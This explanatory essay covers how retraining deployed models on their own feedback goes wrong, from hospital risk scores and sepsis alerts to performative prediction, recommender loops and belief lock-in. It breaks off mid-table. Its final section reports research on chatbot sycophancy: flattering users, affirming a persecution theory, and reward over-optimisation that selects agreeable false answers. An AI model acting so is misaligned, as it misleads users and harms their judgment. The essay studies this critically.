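Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100. The treatment prevents 45 of the 60 from deteriorating and harms nobody.

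| | Would deteriorate untreated | Would stay stable anyway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and treated | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Recorded as deteriorating | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Recorded as stable | 45 | 40 | 85 |

In the record, the 45 patients whom the warning helped to save look the same as the 40 false alarms. A developer who reads the record at face value will conclude that 85% of the warnings were wrong, when only 40% were. If she retrains the model on this record, it will put such patients' risk of deteriorating at 15%, down from 60%. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, it will then leave all 100 untreated, and 60 will deteriorate instead of 15.

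This is a practical concern for developers who update a model already in use. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of SPARRA, a score that estimates the risk of emergency hospital admission in Scotland. Family doctors could see the third version's scores while the developers were building the fourth. If a doctor prevented an admission because of a high score, the patient would look low-risk in the new training data.

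Standard accuracy measures don't solve the problem, and can even favour a harmful model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically and in simulations, for a model that a hospital deploys once and doesn't retrain. In the paper's example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It starts using a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those with good prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

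As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone is treated, 60 of the patients with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones survive six months. When the centre stops treating fast tumours, only 20 of the patients with fast tumours survive. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because 20 more of the patients the model predicted would die have died.

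The reverse can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk, because good treatment brings those patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's, which lowers the AUC. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some harmful models had a stable or rising AUC even when treatment effects were not extreme.

They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the patients given a 60% risk have the outcome. For the 100 flagged patients, a predicted rate of 60% and a recorded rate of 15% are what we should expect if the model led to effective treatment.

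These proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but that is no reason for a developer to trust the accuracy figures more.

### Keeping a comparison group

The simplest remedy is to record what staff did after each warning, and when. The developer can then estimate the risk without treatment from patients who didn't receive any. Suppose doctors had treated only 80 of the 100 flagged patients. If they had chosen the other 20 at random, about 12 would have deteriorated, and the developer would have correctly estimated the risk at 60%. But doctors don't choose at random, as the kidney stone figures showed. If they had left the 20 healthiest-looking patients untreated, perhaps 3 would have deteriorated, and the developer would again have estimated the risk at 15%.

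According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, methods for predicting a patient's outcome under each possible treatment need either large, good-quality trials or records of everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. Databases usually don't include a doctor's impression that a patient looks grey, for example.

The hospital could instead choose at random which flagged patients go untreated. With 20 such patients, it should expect 12 to deteriorate rather than 3, so nine more people would be harmed, and the estimated rate of deterioration without treatment could still be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. This would be indefensible if doctors already know that the treatment works. Withholding the warnings themselves is easier to justify while nobody knows whether they improve on ordinary care, because the patients without them may turn out to do better.

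Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some caregivers, chosen at random, get the model and the others work as before. The trial shows whether patients do better when their doctors have the model, which is what the hospital needs to know. It doesn't measure the risk without treatment, because doctors in the comparison group still treat anyone they think is ill. The comparison group's records are also useful for retraining, since the model's warnings haven't affected them.

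*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds that hospitals have run only a handful of such trials. It notes that many studies compare outcomes before and after a model's introduction, which mixes the model's effect with those of other changes. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that a trial usually takes a year or more, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

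One compromise is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward eventually gets the model, in random order, and serves as a comparison until then. This is easier to defend to patients and staff, but the comparison ends when the last ward gets the model. A developer who keeps retraining the model needs a lasting comparison, and the better the model seems, the harder it is to justify leaving anyone without it.

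### Whether an override is evidence of an error

Like a thumbs-down, an override by trained staff is evidence that a warning was wrong only if staff reject wrong warnings more often than right ones. Developers therefore can't always count overrides instead of waiting for outcomes, because staff sometimes hardly look at a warning before rejecting it.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used. At a large academic hospital, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospital stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. To illustrate, if 7% of patients developed sepsis and each stay with an alert counted as one alert, the model would raise 180 alerts in 1,000 stays, of which about 23 would be right and 157 false.

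Staff at one hospital might dismiss nine alerts in ten by habit, whatever the patient's condition. Staff at another might check each patient and dismiss 95% of the false alerts and 30% of the correct ones.

| | Dismissed by habit | Dismissed after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts dismissed | 162 | 156 |
| Share of dismissed alerts that were false | 87% | 96% |
| Alerts acted on | 18 | 24 |
| Share of acted-on alerts that were right | 13% | 67% |

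The override rates are almost the same, and most overrides in both hospitals are correct. But the habitual overrides don't show which alerts were wrong. They are mostly correct only because 87% of all the alerts were false. A developer who trains on them will train the model to alert less often for all patients, including those with sepsis.

*From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* concludes from the Epic case that staff soon ignore an alert that fires too often, a habit called alert fatigue. Automation bias is the opposite error, the tendency to defer to a system even when one's own judgment would have been right. If a tired doctor accepts a wrong recommendation, the log records it as agreement.

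Even a careful override may not mean the system was wrong. A doctor may dismiss a correct sepsis alert because the patient is already on antibiotics or has declined further treatment. The alert was useless to her, but it would be a mistake to teach the model that the patient had no sepsis. Asking operators for a reason, as Airbnb did with its support agents, helps, though someone who dismisses alerts by reflex may also pick the first reason listed.

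A more reliable method would be to have independent reviewers examine a random sample of cases, including accepted recommendations as well as overrides. They should judge each case from what was known at the time, before seeing the model's output or the operator's decision. For some decisions, staff could also record their own judgment before the system shows its recommendation. Both take time that busy wards don't have, so a developer would probably have to settle for small samples. She would still learn more about the model's errors from a few hundred reviewed cases than from a hundred thousand unexamined dismissals.

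### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Providers must also supply the system in a way that enables its users to stay aware of automation bias.

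Making operators aware of automation bias may not achieve much by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can warn nurses not to rely too much on its system, but it can't fix a staff shortage that leaves them too little time to check the system's output.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the system's future inputs, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It isn't clear that this covers the hospital case, where the warnings were correct and the bias entered the data because doctors acted on them. A sensible regulator would read the article broadly, since the retrained model is just as dangerous whether or not the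 original outputs were biased.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release, mainly by collecting, documenting and analysing data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, including data that the organisations using it may supply (Springlex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, 2024). A provider who measures only accuracy could conclude that a harmful model works, or withdraw a useful one because its warnings no longer seem to come true. The provider would also need data on treatments and patients' outcomes.

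Most of these rules did not yet apply in late 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force on July 27 postponed Articles 14 and 15. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are high-risk as part of a regulated product. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

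FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment kept the general starting date of August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* therefore lists the duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents as applicable from that day. But the amendment postponed other rules, including those that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whom, if anyone, the monitoring duty binds before December 2027. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans.

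### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a related problem with AI-enabled medical devices. Requiring fresh approval for each significant change would slow companies in correcting faults that doctors report, but without any approval, patients might get a version that nobody has checked. The agency addresses this with predetermined change control plans. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that a company submits the plan with its original marketing application and, once the FDA has authorised it, can make the changes it covers without applying again.

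A predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

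Such a plan forces a company to decide how it will test an update before it has a version it wants to release, which makes it harder to pick a flattering test. But van Amsterdam and colleagues complain that the monitoring in the FDA's earlier guiding principles, from 2021 and 2023, seems to centre on predictive performance. Suppose the maker of the hospital warning system has a plan that allows retraining every six months, provided the new version predicts recent patients' outcomes more accurately than the old one. The version that gives the 100 flagged patients a 15% risk would pass easily, because 15 of them did deteriorate, while the version that gave them a 60% risk and helped to save 45 of them would fail. A safer plan would require the company to test new versions on patients whose doctors hadn't seen the warnings, or at least to take account of who received treatment.

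## How a system changes the feedback it learns from

In the hospital example, doctors acted on a model's warnings and so changed the records from which its next version would learn. Researchers call this performativity, meaning that acting on a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. It also happens in consumer products. When a video site predicts that you will like a clip, it puts the clip at the top of the page, and you watch it partly because of its position.

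Data can also drift, or change for reasons unrelated to the system. A shop gets more questions about refunds after Christmas, whichever chatbot it uses. Drift looks like performativity, where the system itself changes the data, because in both cases a log shows an old model fitting new data badly. A developer can separate the two with an A/B test, because drift would have happened with any model. Developers usually respond to both by retraining. This brings the model up to date after drift, but under performativity the retrained model changes the data again.

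Some predictions make themselves true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer may default and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes it harder for her to repay. Other predictions make themselves false, as when a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear and drivers switch to that road and fill it up.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it made reliable economic forecasts impossible. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose 80% of drivers would take a bridge if the app predicted that nobody would, and 20% would take it if the app predicted that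 everybody would. If the share falls in a straight line in between, a forecast of 50% comes true.

A system's effects on user behaviour can be large. *Performative Power*, a 2022 paper on how far platforms can steer people, uses search-ad data in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, an increase of 21% over the second slot's average. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform that shows its average user about 400 videos a day. A campaign that changed at most one in 400 recommendations raised total use by about 2% and night use by nearly 15% that week, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. A developer who retrained the system on data from those weeks would be training it partly on behaviour the campaign had caused.

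### A stable model and the best model

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model a developer releases. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. They write D(θ) for the data that people produce while model θ is in use, and define its performative risk as

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

The model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal. A developer can rarely search for it directly, because she doesn't know what data an unreleased model would produce. She can instead fit a new model to the data that the current one produced, release it, and repeat. If refitting returns the model she already has, that model is performatively stable.

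A stable model need not be the best one, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. There are two kinds of coin, which are mirror images, so it is enough to follow the kind that favours heads:

- predicted chance of heads = 0.5 + θ
- actual chance of heads = 0.5 + μ + εθ

Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. Let μ be 0.2 and ε be 0.1. Retraining sets the new θ to 0.2 plus a tenth of the old one, so starting from zero it gives

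0 → 0.2 → 0.22 → 0.222 → …

and settles at μ / (1 − ε) = 0.2222. The model then predicts heads 72.2% of the time, and the coin lands heads 72.2% of the time.

But the average squared error, including the prediction's effect on the coin, is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.8θ². This is lowest at θ = μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and the coin lands heads 72.5% of the time. The model's error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2000 against 0.2006), because a higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. If the developer retrained this model, θ would fall to 0.225, and further rounds would return it to 0.2222.

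Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing error learning and steering. A video site can learn what people like, or it can steer them towards tastes that are easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the predictions have the lowest error, so the optimal model may be worse for the people it steers. (Deliberate influence on users comes up in the next section.)

With the coin, the stable model is nearly as good as the best one, but the gap can be much wider. Suppose that 8% of a group of borrowers would default at a low interest rate and 20% at a high one, and that a bank charges the high rate whenever it predicts a risk above 10%. If its model predicts 20%, the bank charges the high rate and 20% default. If its model predicts 8%, the bank charges the low rate and 8% default. Both models are stable, so retraining will not move the bank from the first to the second.

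Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data at such a point never contradict the model. The bank can easily check that its model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether the answer changes. But it can't tell from its records whether the model is the best one, because they don't show how these borrowers would have behaved at the low rate. The bank has to offer some of them that rate to find out.

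### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under two conditions. The data must respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and the loss must be smooth and curve steeply enough around its minimum that slightly different data lead to only a slightly different model. Each round then changes the model less than the round before, and in the coin example each change is a tenth of the previous one.

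They also prove that retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. In their simplest example, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, much as drivers avoid whichever road the app shows as busy. A developer who first predicts 0 sees the outcome 1, so she predicts 1 next. She then sees 0, and her predictions keep alternating between 0 and 1.

"Performative Prediction" tests its theory in a simulation based on 18,357 real credit records, in which applicants change three details, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Repeated retraining settled on a stable model within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the model, but diverged when they responded strongly. Because the applicants' responses were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how strongly actual borrowers respond.

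In practice, the data often change abruptly as predictions change. For example, public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite data from Wisconsin in which the graduation rate changes abruptly at the cutoff. A tiny change in a prediction near the cutoff can make a large difference to the student, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

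Farina and Perdomo prove a result that needs no assumption about how people respond. There may be no single stable model, but a developer can pick at random among the versions that a "no-regret" learning method has produced, and this mixture becomes as close to stable as she likes if the method runs for long enough. A method has no regret if, over time, its average loss is almost as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Retraining only on the latest data doesn't qualify, but retraining on all the data so far does for squared error. In the alternating example it gives

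0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, …

which closes in on 0.5, the best possible value. This is a reason to keep old data, which Cursor's policy of training only on reactions to the current version gives up. The guarantee is still only about stability, though, and the bank's 20% model would pass it.

Each round also exposes real people to another version of the system. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for ways to reach stability with few releases. To know whether the original theorem covers her system, a developer has to find out how strongly her data respond to the system. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats estimating this response from data as a key step, because uncertainty in one round carries over into the next.

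### Whether quality wins in the end

On a large platform the response may be anything but weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining does then. One of his examples is a site that predicts how long people will watch a video and gives videos with high predictions more prominence. He assumes that the average watch time is α × quality + β × the current prediction, so β measures the site's own influence. The developer may also add a penalty δ on large predictions. Retraining then follows the rule

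new prediction = (α × quality + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

Let α and quality both be 1, and start from a prediction of zero:

| β | δ | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, … | Settles at 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13, … | Grows without limit |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.88, 1.16, 1.37, … | Settles at 2 |

In general, a positive β leads to convergence if it is below 1 + δ, and the limit is α × quality / (1 + δ − β). Developers normally use such penalties, known as regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty limits the feedback.

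The predictions in the first and third rows both end at 2, but only the first is accurate. With β at 0.5, people watch for 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 units of time, as predicted. With β at 1.5, they watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 units, twice the prediction, because the penalty makes the predictions stable by making them too low.

That may not matter if the site only needs to rank the videos. When β is the same for every video, each score settles at the video's quality times the same number. Videos of quality 1.0 and 0.8 settle at 2.0 and 1.6 in both stable cases, so the scores are inflated but the better video still comes first.

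With β at 0.5 and no penalty, the better video comes first even after a bad start. If the weaker video starts with a score of 5 and the better one starts at 0, the better video overtakes it in the fourth round, by 1.88 to 1.81. With β at 1.5 and no penalty, a head start of only 1 keeps the weaker video ahead for ever. Adding the penalty of 1 lets the better video come first again.

Hardt says that if a click is 90% the result of the site's ranking and 10% the result of quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. If β is 0.9, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 99% of it takes 44 rounds. That is nine days at one round every five hours, but almost four years at one a month, and people's tastes may have changed by then. Hardt proves his results from the assumed formula, and mostly for unlimited data, so we would need measurements to tell whether a real site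 behaves this way.

He shows how a developer could estimate β from three successive versions. In the first row of the table, the predictions rise by 1 and then by 0.5, and dividing the second rise by the first gives a β of 0.5. The method works only if nothing else changes. Suppose a news event raises the video's appeal from 1 to 1.2 before the second round. The prediction then rises by 0.7 instead of 0.5, and a developer who uses the ratio will put β at 0.7 because she has counted the drift in appeal as feedback.

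### When influence is unequal

The ranking is much less secure if the site influences some videos more than others. People may look for a lecture by name and find it wherever the site puts it, while a celebrity clip gets most of its views from being on the front page. Let the lecture have a quality of 1.0 and a β of 0.2, and the clip a quality of 0.8 and a β of 0.6. Without a penalty, they settle at

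- lecture: 1.0 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25
- clip: 0.8 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.0

The order is reversed even though retraining has converged and both predictions are accurate. Hardt's analysis of unequal influence allows for this, since each video then has its own multiplier. His conclusion that the ranking by quality is preserved is too broad, because the ranking can change when influence differs enough between items.

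A large enough penalty would rank the lecture first again. With δ at 2, the lecture scores 0.36 and the other video 0.33, and any δ above 1.2 gives the right order. But the developer can't tell how large a penalty she needs without knowing how much influence she has over each video. Shrinking every score also probably wouldn't reduce that influence, because the highest-scoring video still gets the top slot, whether its score is 2 or 0.36.

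For rankings, Hardt suggests rescaling the scores to a fixed overall size after each round. He proves that this recovers the right order however strong the feedback is, as long as the feedback is positive and equal for all items (and in some more general cases). It doesn't help here, because if the developer scales the two scores so that their squares add up to 1, they settle at 0.67 for the lecture and 0.74 for the clip. She would do better to show some videos in random positions, measure how much a good position adds to each, and correct for it.

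Hardt also applies the argument to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If a tenth of each new training set is human writing and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by a tenth each round. Keeping old data steadied the alternating predictions, but here it slows progress by preserving an early mistake. If the developer keeps all the earlier text, halving the remaining gap eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

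In both cases Hardt relies on something the system can't change, such as the quality of a video or the way people write. But people who use a chatbot every day may come to write, or even think, more like it.

### Users who settle into habits

The best evidence on how users change comes from chat logs. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 users through about 140,000 WildChat sessions and separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. Frequent users kept bringing new kinds of task at a steady rate, but their phrasing settled after about five sessions into only two to four types of expression on average.

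Users' phrasing did not become more alike. The average distance between different users' phrasing stayed at about 0.156 (0 means identical), while the distance between one user's successive prompts was between 0.08 and 0.11. Early habits also lasted. People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. This might only show that some people are consistently more polite than others. Zhu and colleagues tried to account for such differences, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish causes.

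These habits affect what a developer can learn from her logs. Suppose the first version of a chatbot is bad at reading spreadsheets, so users stop asking it to read them. When a later version can read them well, the logs contain few such requests, and the developer may conclude that nobody wants the feature. If she replays old conversations to test the new version, she will mostly test it on questions people learned to ask the old one. Habits can weaken, though. Users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their phrasing again.

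A trend can appear in the logs even when individual users haven't changed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024, along with a random sample of all conversations. Across the whole service, simple factual queries fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%. Most of this drop came from new users who arrived with different habits. Individual users hardly changed, so the drop is little evidence that people were learning to use the tool for harder work.

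### The lock-in hypothesis

A more worrying possibility is that chatbots make people's beliefs converge. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn them again from people who are now surer of them. It predicts that this will eventually entrench false beliefs.

Their mathematical model is based on double counting. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that she suspects a medicine gives her headaches. A later version, trained on conversations like hers, tells her that the medicine may cause headaches. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, and the next version learns from her greater confidence. Everyone keeps receiving new evidence, but if people and the chatbot trust each other enough, the confidence they gain from repeating each other's views grows faster than the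 evidence does.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the tipping point comes when

number of users × the chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot = 1

A trust of 0.1 means counting the other side's stated confidence at a tenth of its face value. With 100 users, trust above 0.1 on both sides is enough to cross the threshold. Beliefs converge to the truth below the threshold and have zero chance of doing so above it. Hardt's formula has the same kind of threshold, where a β above 1 without a penalty let the weaker video keep its head start forever.

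The theorem doesn't show how false the final belief will be. A group whose early evidence was good could settle on something very close to the truth. The condition also doesn't hold automatically for a chatbot with millions of users, because people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as the group gets larger, as Qiu and colleagues point out.

They then simulated the process in words, using a language model to play 100 people with different opinions on each of four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. The same model played an authority that read and summarized everyone's opinions. Each simulated person then revised their view according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. On all four questions, opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

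Simple averaging would have pulled opinions towards the middle, so the move to an extreme may come partly from the leanings of the language model that simulated every participant. The simulated people also received no new evidence during the debate. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen, but it doesn't measure how real people respond to a chatbot.

In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) model a joint decline in human thinking and data quality as people rely more on AI. Their equations assume that reliance weakens thinking and that AI output lowers data quality, so the simulated decline mostly restates the assumptions. They describe the model as conceptual and say they haven't validated it quantitatively.

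### What the chat logs show about lock-in

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured how diverse these were. Over the year, this diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They also looked at three dates on which WildChat switched to a new version of one of these models. They reasoned that if each version learns from people whom earlier versions influenced, the trend in diversity should bend downwards at each switch. It did so all three times on their main measure, but the third result is shaky because it was statistically significant on only two of their six measures.

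The pattern could have other explanations. The mix of users may have changed, as it did at Bing Copilot. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually. They found declines on all six measures after new versions, but only two were significant, and the decline on their main measure was not. Something else may also have happened around the release dates, and with only three dates, coincidence is hard to rule out. WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they most resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and that much of the later data comes from automated prompts. Qiu and colleagues removed almost 98,000 conversations that looked like templates, but some automated prompts may remain.

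Even if the new versions did cause the drops, that wouldn't show that there is a feedback loop. A new version may differ from the old one in many ways, and blander answers alone might lead people to raise a narrower range of ideas. The test could have come out the same if OpenAI had trained the new versions on no recent user data. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occur.

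They suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots and outsiders could run with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To isolate the loop's effect, a company would need to compare two versions of its chatbot that differed only in whether their training included recent conversations, and run both for long enough to affect what people believe.

### Whether retraining on users' writing makes it uniform

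Writing style is easier to analyse than belief. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model authors who each have a preferred style but move part of the way towards a chatbot's. If λ is the strength of that pull, an author ends up with

final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × the chatbot's style

Suppose Ana opens 10% of her emails with "Hi" and Ben opens 50% of his with it, while the chatbot does so 90% of the time. With λ at 0.5, Ana ends at 50% and Ben at 70%, so the gap between them halves from 40 points to 20.

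Now suppose the developer keeps retraining the chatbot on what Ana and Ben write, with equal weight on each. The chatbot's own rate falls to 30%, the average of their preferences. Ana ends at 20% and Ben at 40%, so the gap is again 20 points. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that when everyone feels the same pull, retraining on users' writing leaves the differences between them the same as with a chatbot that never changes. Retraining does change the style that people move towards. The shared chatbot narrows the differences, but some remain as long as λ is below 1.

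If some authors conform more than others, retraining can also affect the differences between them. In simulations with 100 authors who conformed to different degrees, a retrained chatbot left less diversity than a fixed one. None of these figures comes from real writers, and the proof assumes that each author's preferred style never changes. If Ana came to prefer the openings she kept seeing, the gap could keep shrinking.

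Personalisation preserves more variety. If each author has her own version of the chatbot, and half of the new writing it learns from is hers and half represents everyone's, the gap between Ana and Ben settles at about 27 points instead of 20. If it learns only from her, the gap returns to the full 40. In the simulations, diversity was three times as high with full personalisation as with none.

But Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a chatbot replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. If Ana's and Ben's chatbots each learn only from their own user, Ana and Ben stay different, but each mostly gets back what they already wrote. This does little harm when Ana asks how to start an email, but it is more serious when she is wrong about her medicine, because her chatbot learns nothing from the people who could correct her.

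## When users approve of answers that harm them

Ana might well enjoy a chatbot that agreed with her about her medicine, and give it a thumbs-up every time. If its developer trained it on her ratings, it would learn to go on misleading her. The general argument behind this worry has three premises:

1. Training on approval makes a model do more of whatever earns approval.
2. People sometimes approve of answers that harm them.
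3. A capable model can find the cases in which approval and benefit part.
4. So training on approval will sometimes produce a model that harms people.

The conclusion does not specify how often this happens or how bad it is, and it does not hold if other parts of training outweigh the approval. How much a developer should worry depends on how well each premise is supported. Most of the research concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users in ways that sacrifice accuracy or their interests.

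### What training on approval amplifies

The first premise needs a qualification, because training mainly strengthens things a model already does at least occasionally. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the effect for a model that earns a reward but pays a penalty for drifting from its starting policy. Say a user has stated something false, and *p* is the probability that the model agrees with her. Under weak optimisation,

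change in p ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting her)

Here β is the strength of the optimisation. A model that almost never agrees with false claims has a *p* close to zero, so there is little agreement to amplify compared with a model whose *p* is 0.5.

Strong optimisation can push the other way, because it depends on the highest-scoring answers and not on the average. As an invented example, take a model that corrects the user half the time, with a score of 1 for every correction. The other half of its answers agree with her. Nine in ten of those are clumsy and score 0, but one in ten is so charming that the reward model gives it a 4. Agreement scores only 0.4 on average, so the reward seems to favour honesty. Now let the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score:

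| Answers written | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen answer agrees with the false claim | 50% | 30% | 23% | 56% | 81% |

When the reward model picks from two or four answers, it is mostly choosing between a correction and a clumsy agreement with the user, and it scores the correction higher. With 32 answers, the set usually includes a charming agreement, which scores highest. The score is a decent guide until it is optimised too hard, a problem known as over-optimisation of a proxy. A developer who tested only up to four answers would conclude that her reward model was making the chatbot more honest.

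Preference training may add less sycophancy than people assume. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, echoes a user's opinions, and flatters people who ask for advice. Training on preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models had picked up most of their sycophancy by the end of instruction tuning. The largest later rise, of nearly 12 points in how often OLMo 3 echoed opinions, appeared after a further stage of reinforcement learning on checkable results, which doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

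That is good evidence against blaming all sycophancy on human approval. It doesn't refute the first premise, since these developers used fixed sets of paired answers, and the effect of such a set depends on what it rewards. The result is also a little worrying, because if a model is already quite sycophantic before it is trained on users' ratings, *p* is well above zero and there are many sycophantic answers that training can reinforce.

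### People who like the wrong answer

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own lives. The chatbot was sycophantic for some participants and not for others. People who talked to the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

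Nobody had judged these quarrels independently, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. A companion experiment avoided that problem by using disputes in which Reddit's readers had found the narrator at fault. The effects were larger there, at 62% and 28%, though the 804 participants only imagined being the narrator. *Science* published a later version in March 2026, with 2,405 participants. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50% on one exploratory measure.

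Ratings from a real product show the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated, to find those that could distort what a person believes, values or does. In some of these, the chatbot confirmed a user's theory that people were persecuting him. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic interest. Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

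The ratings are most informative where the transcript suggests that the harm had already happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message they then regretted, gave ratings well below average. People seem to withdraw their approval once they realize they have been harmed, and users who still hold a false belief haven't realized it.

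These figures are limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, which may have been useful in other ways, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Severe risks of distorting a user's beliefs are also rare, appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary ones.

How much people favour agreement also depends on who they are and what the developer asks of them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, examined three collections of human choices between answers. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one:

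| Who chose | All claims | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
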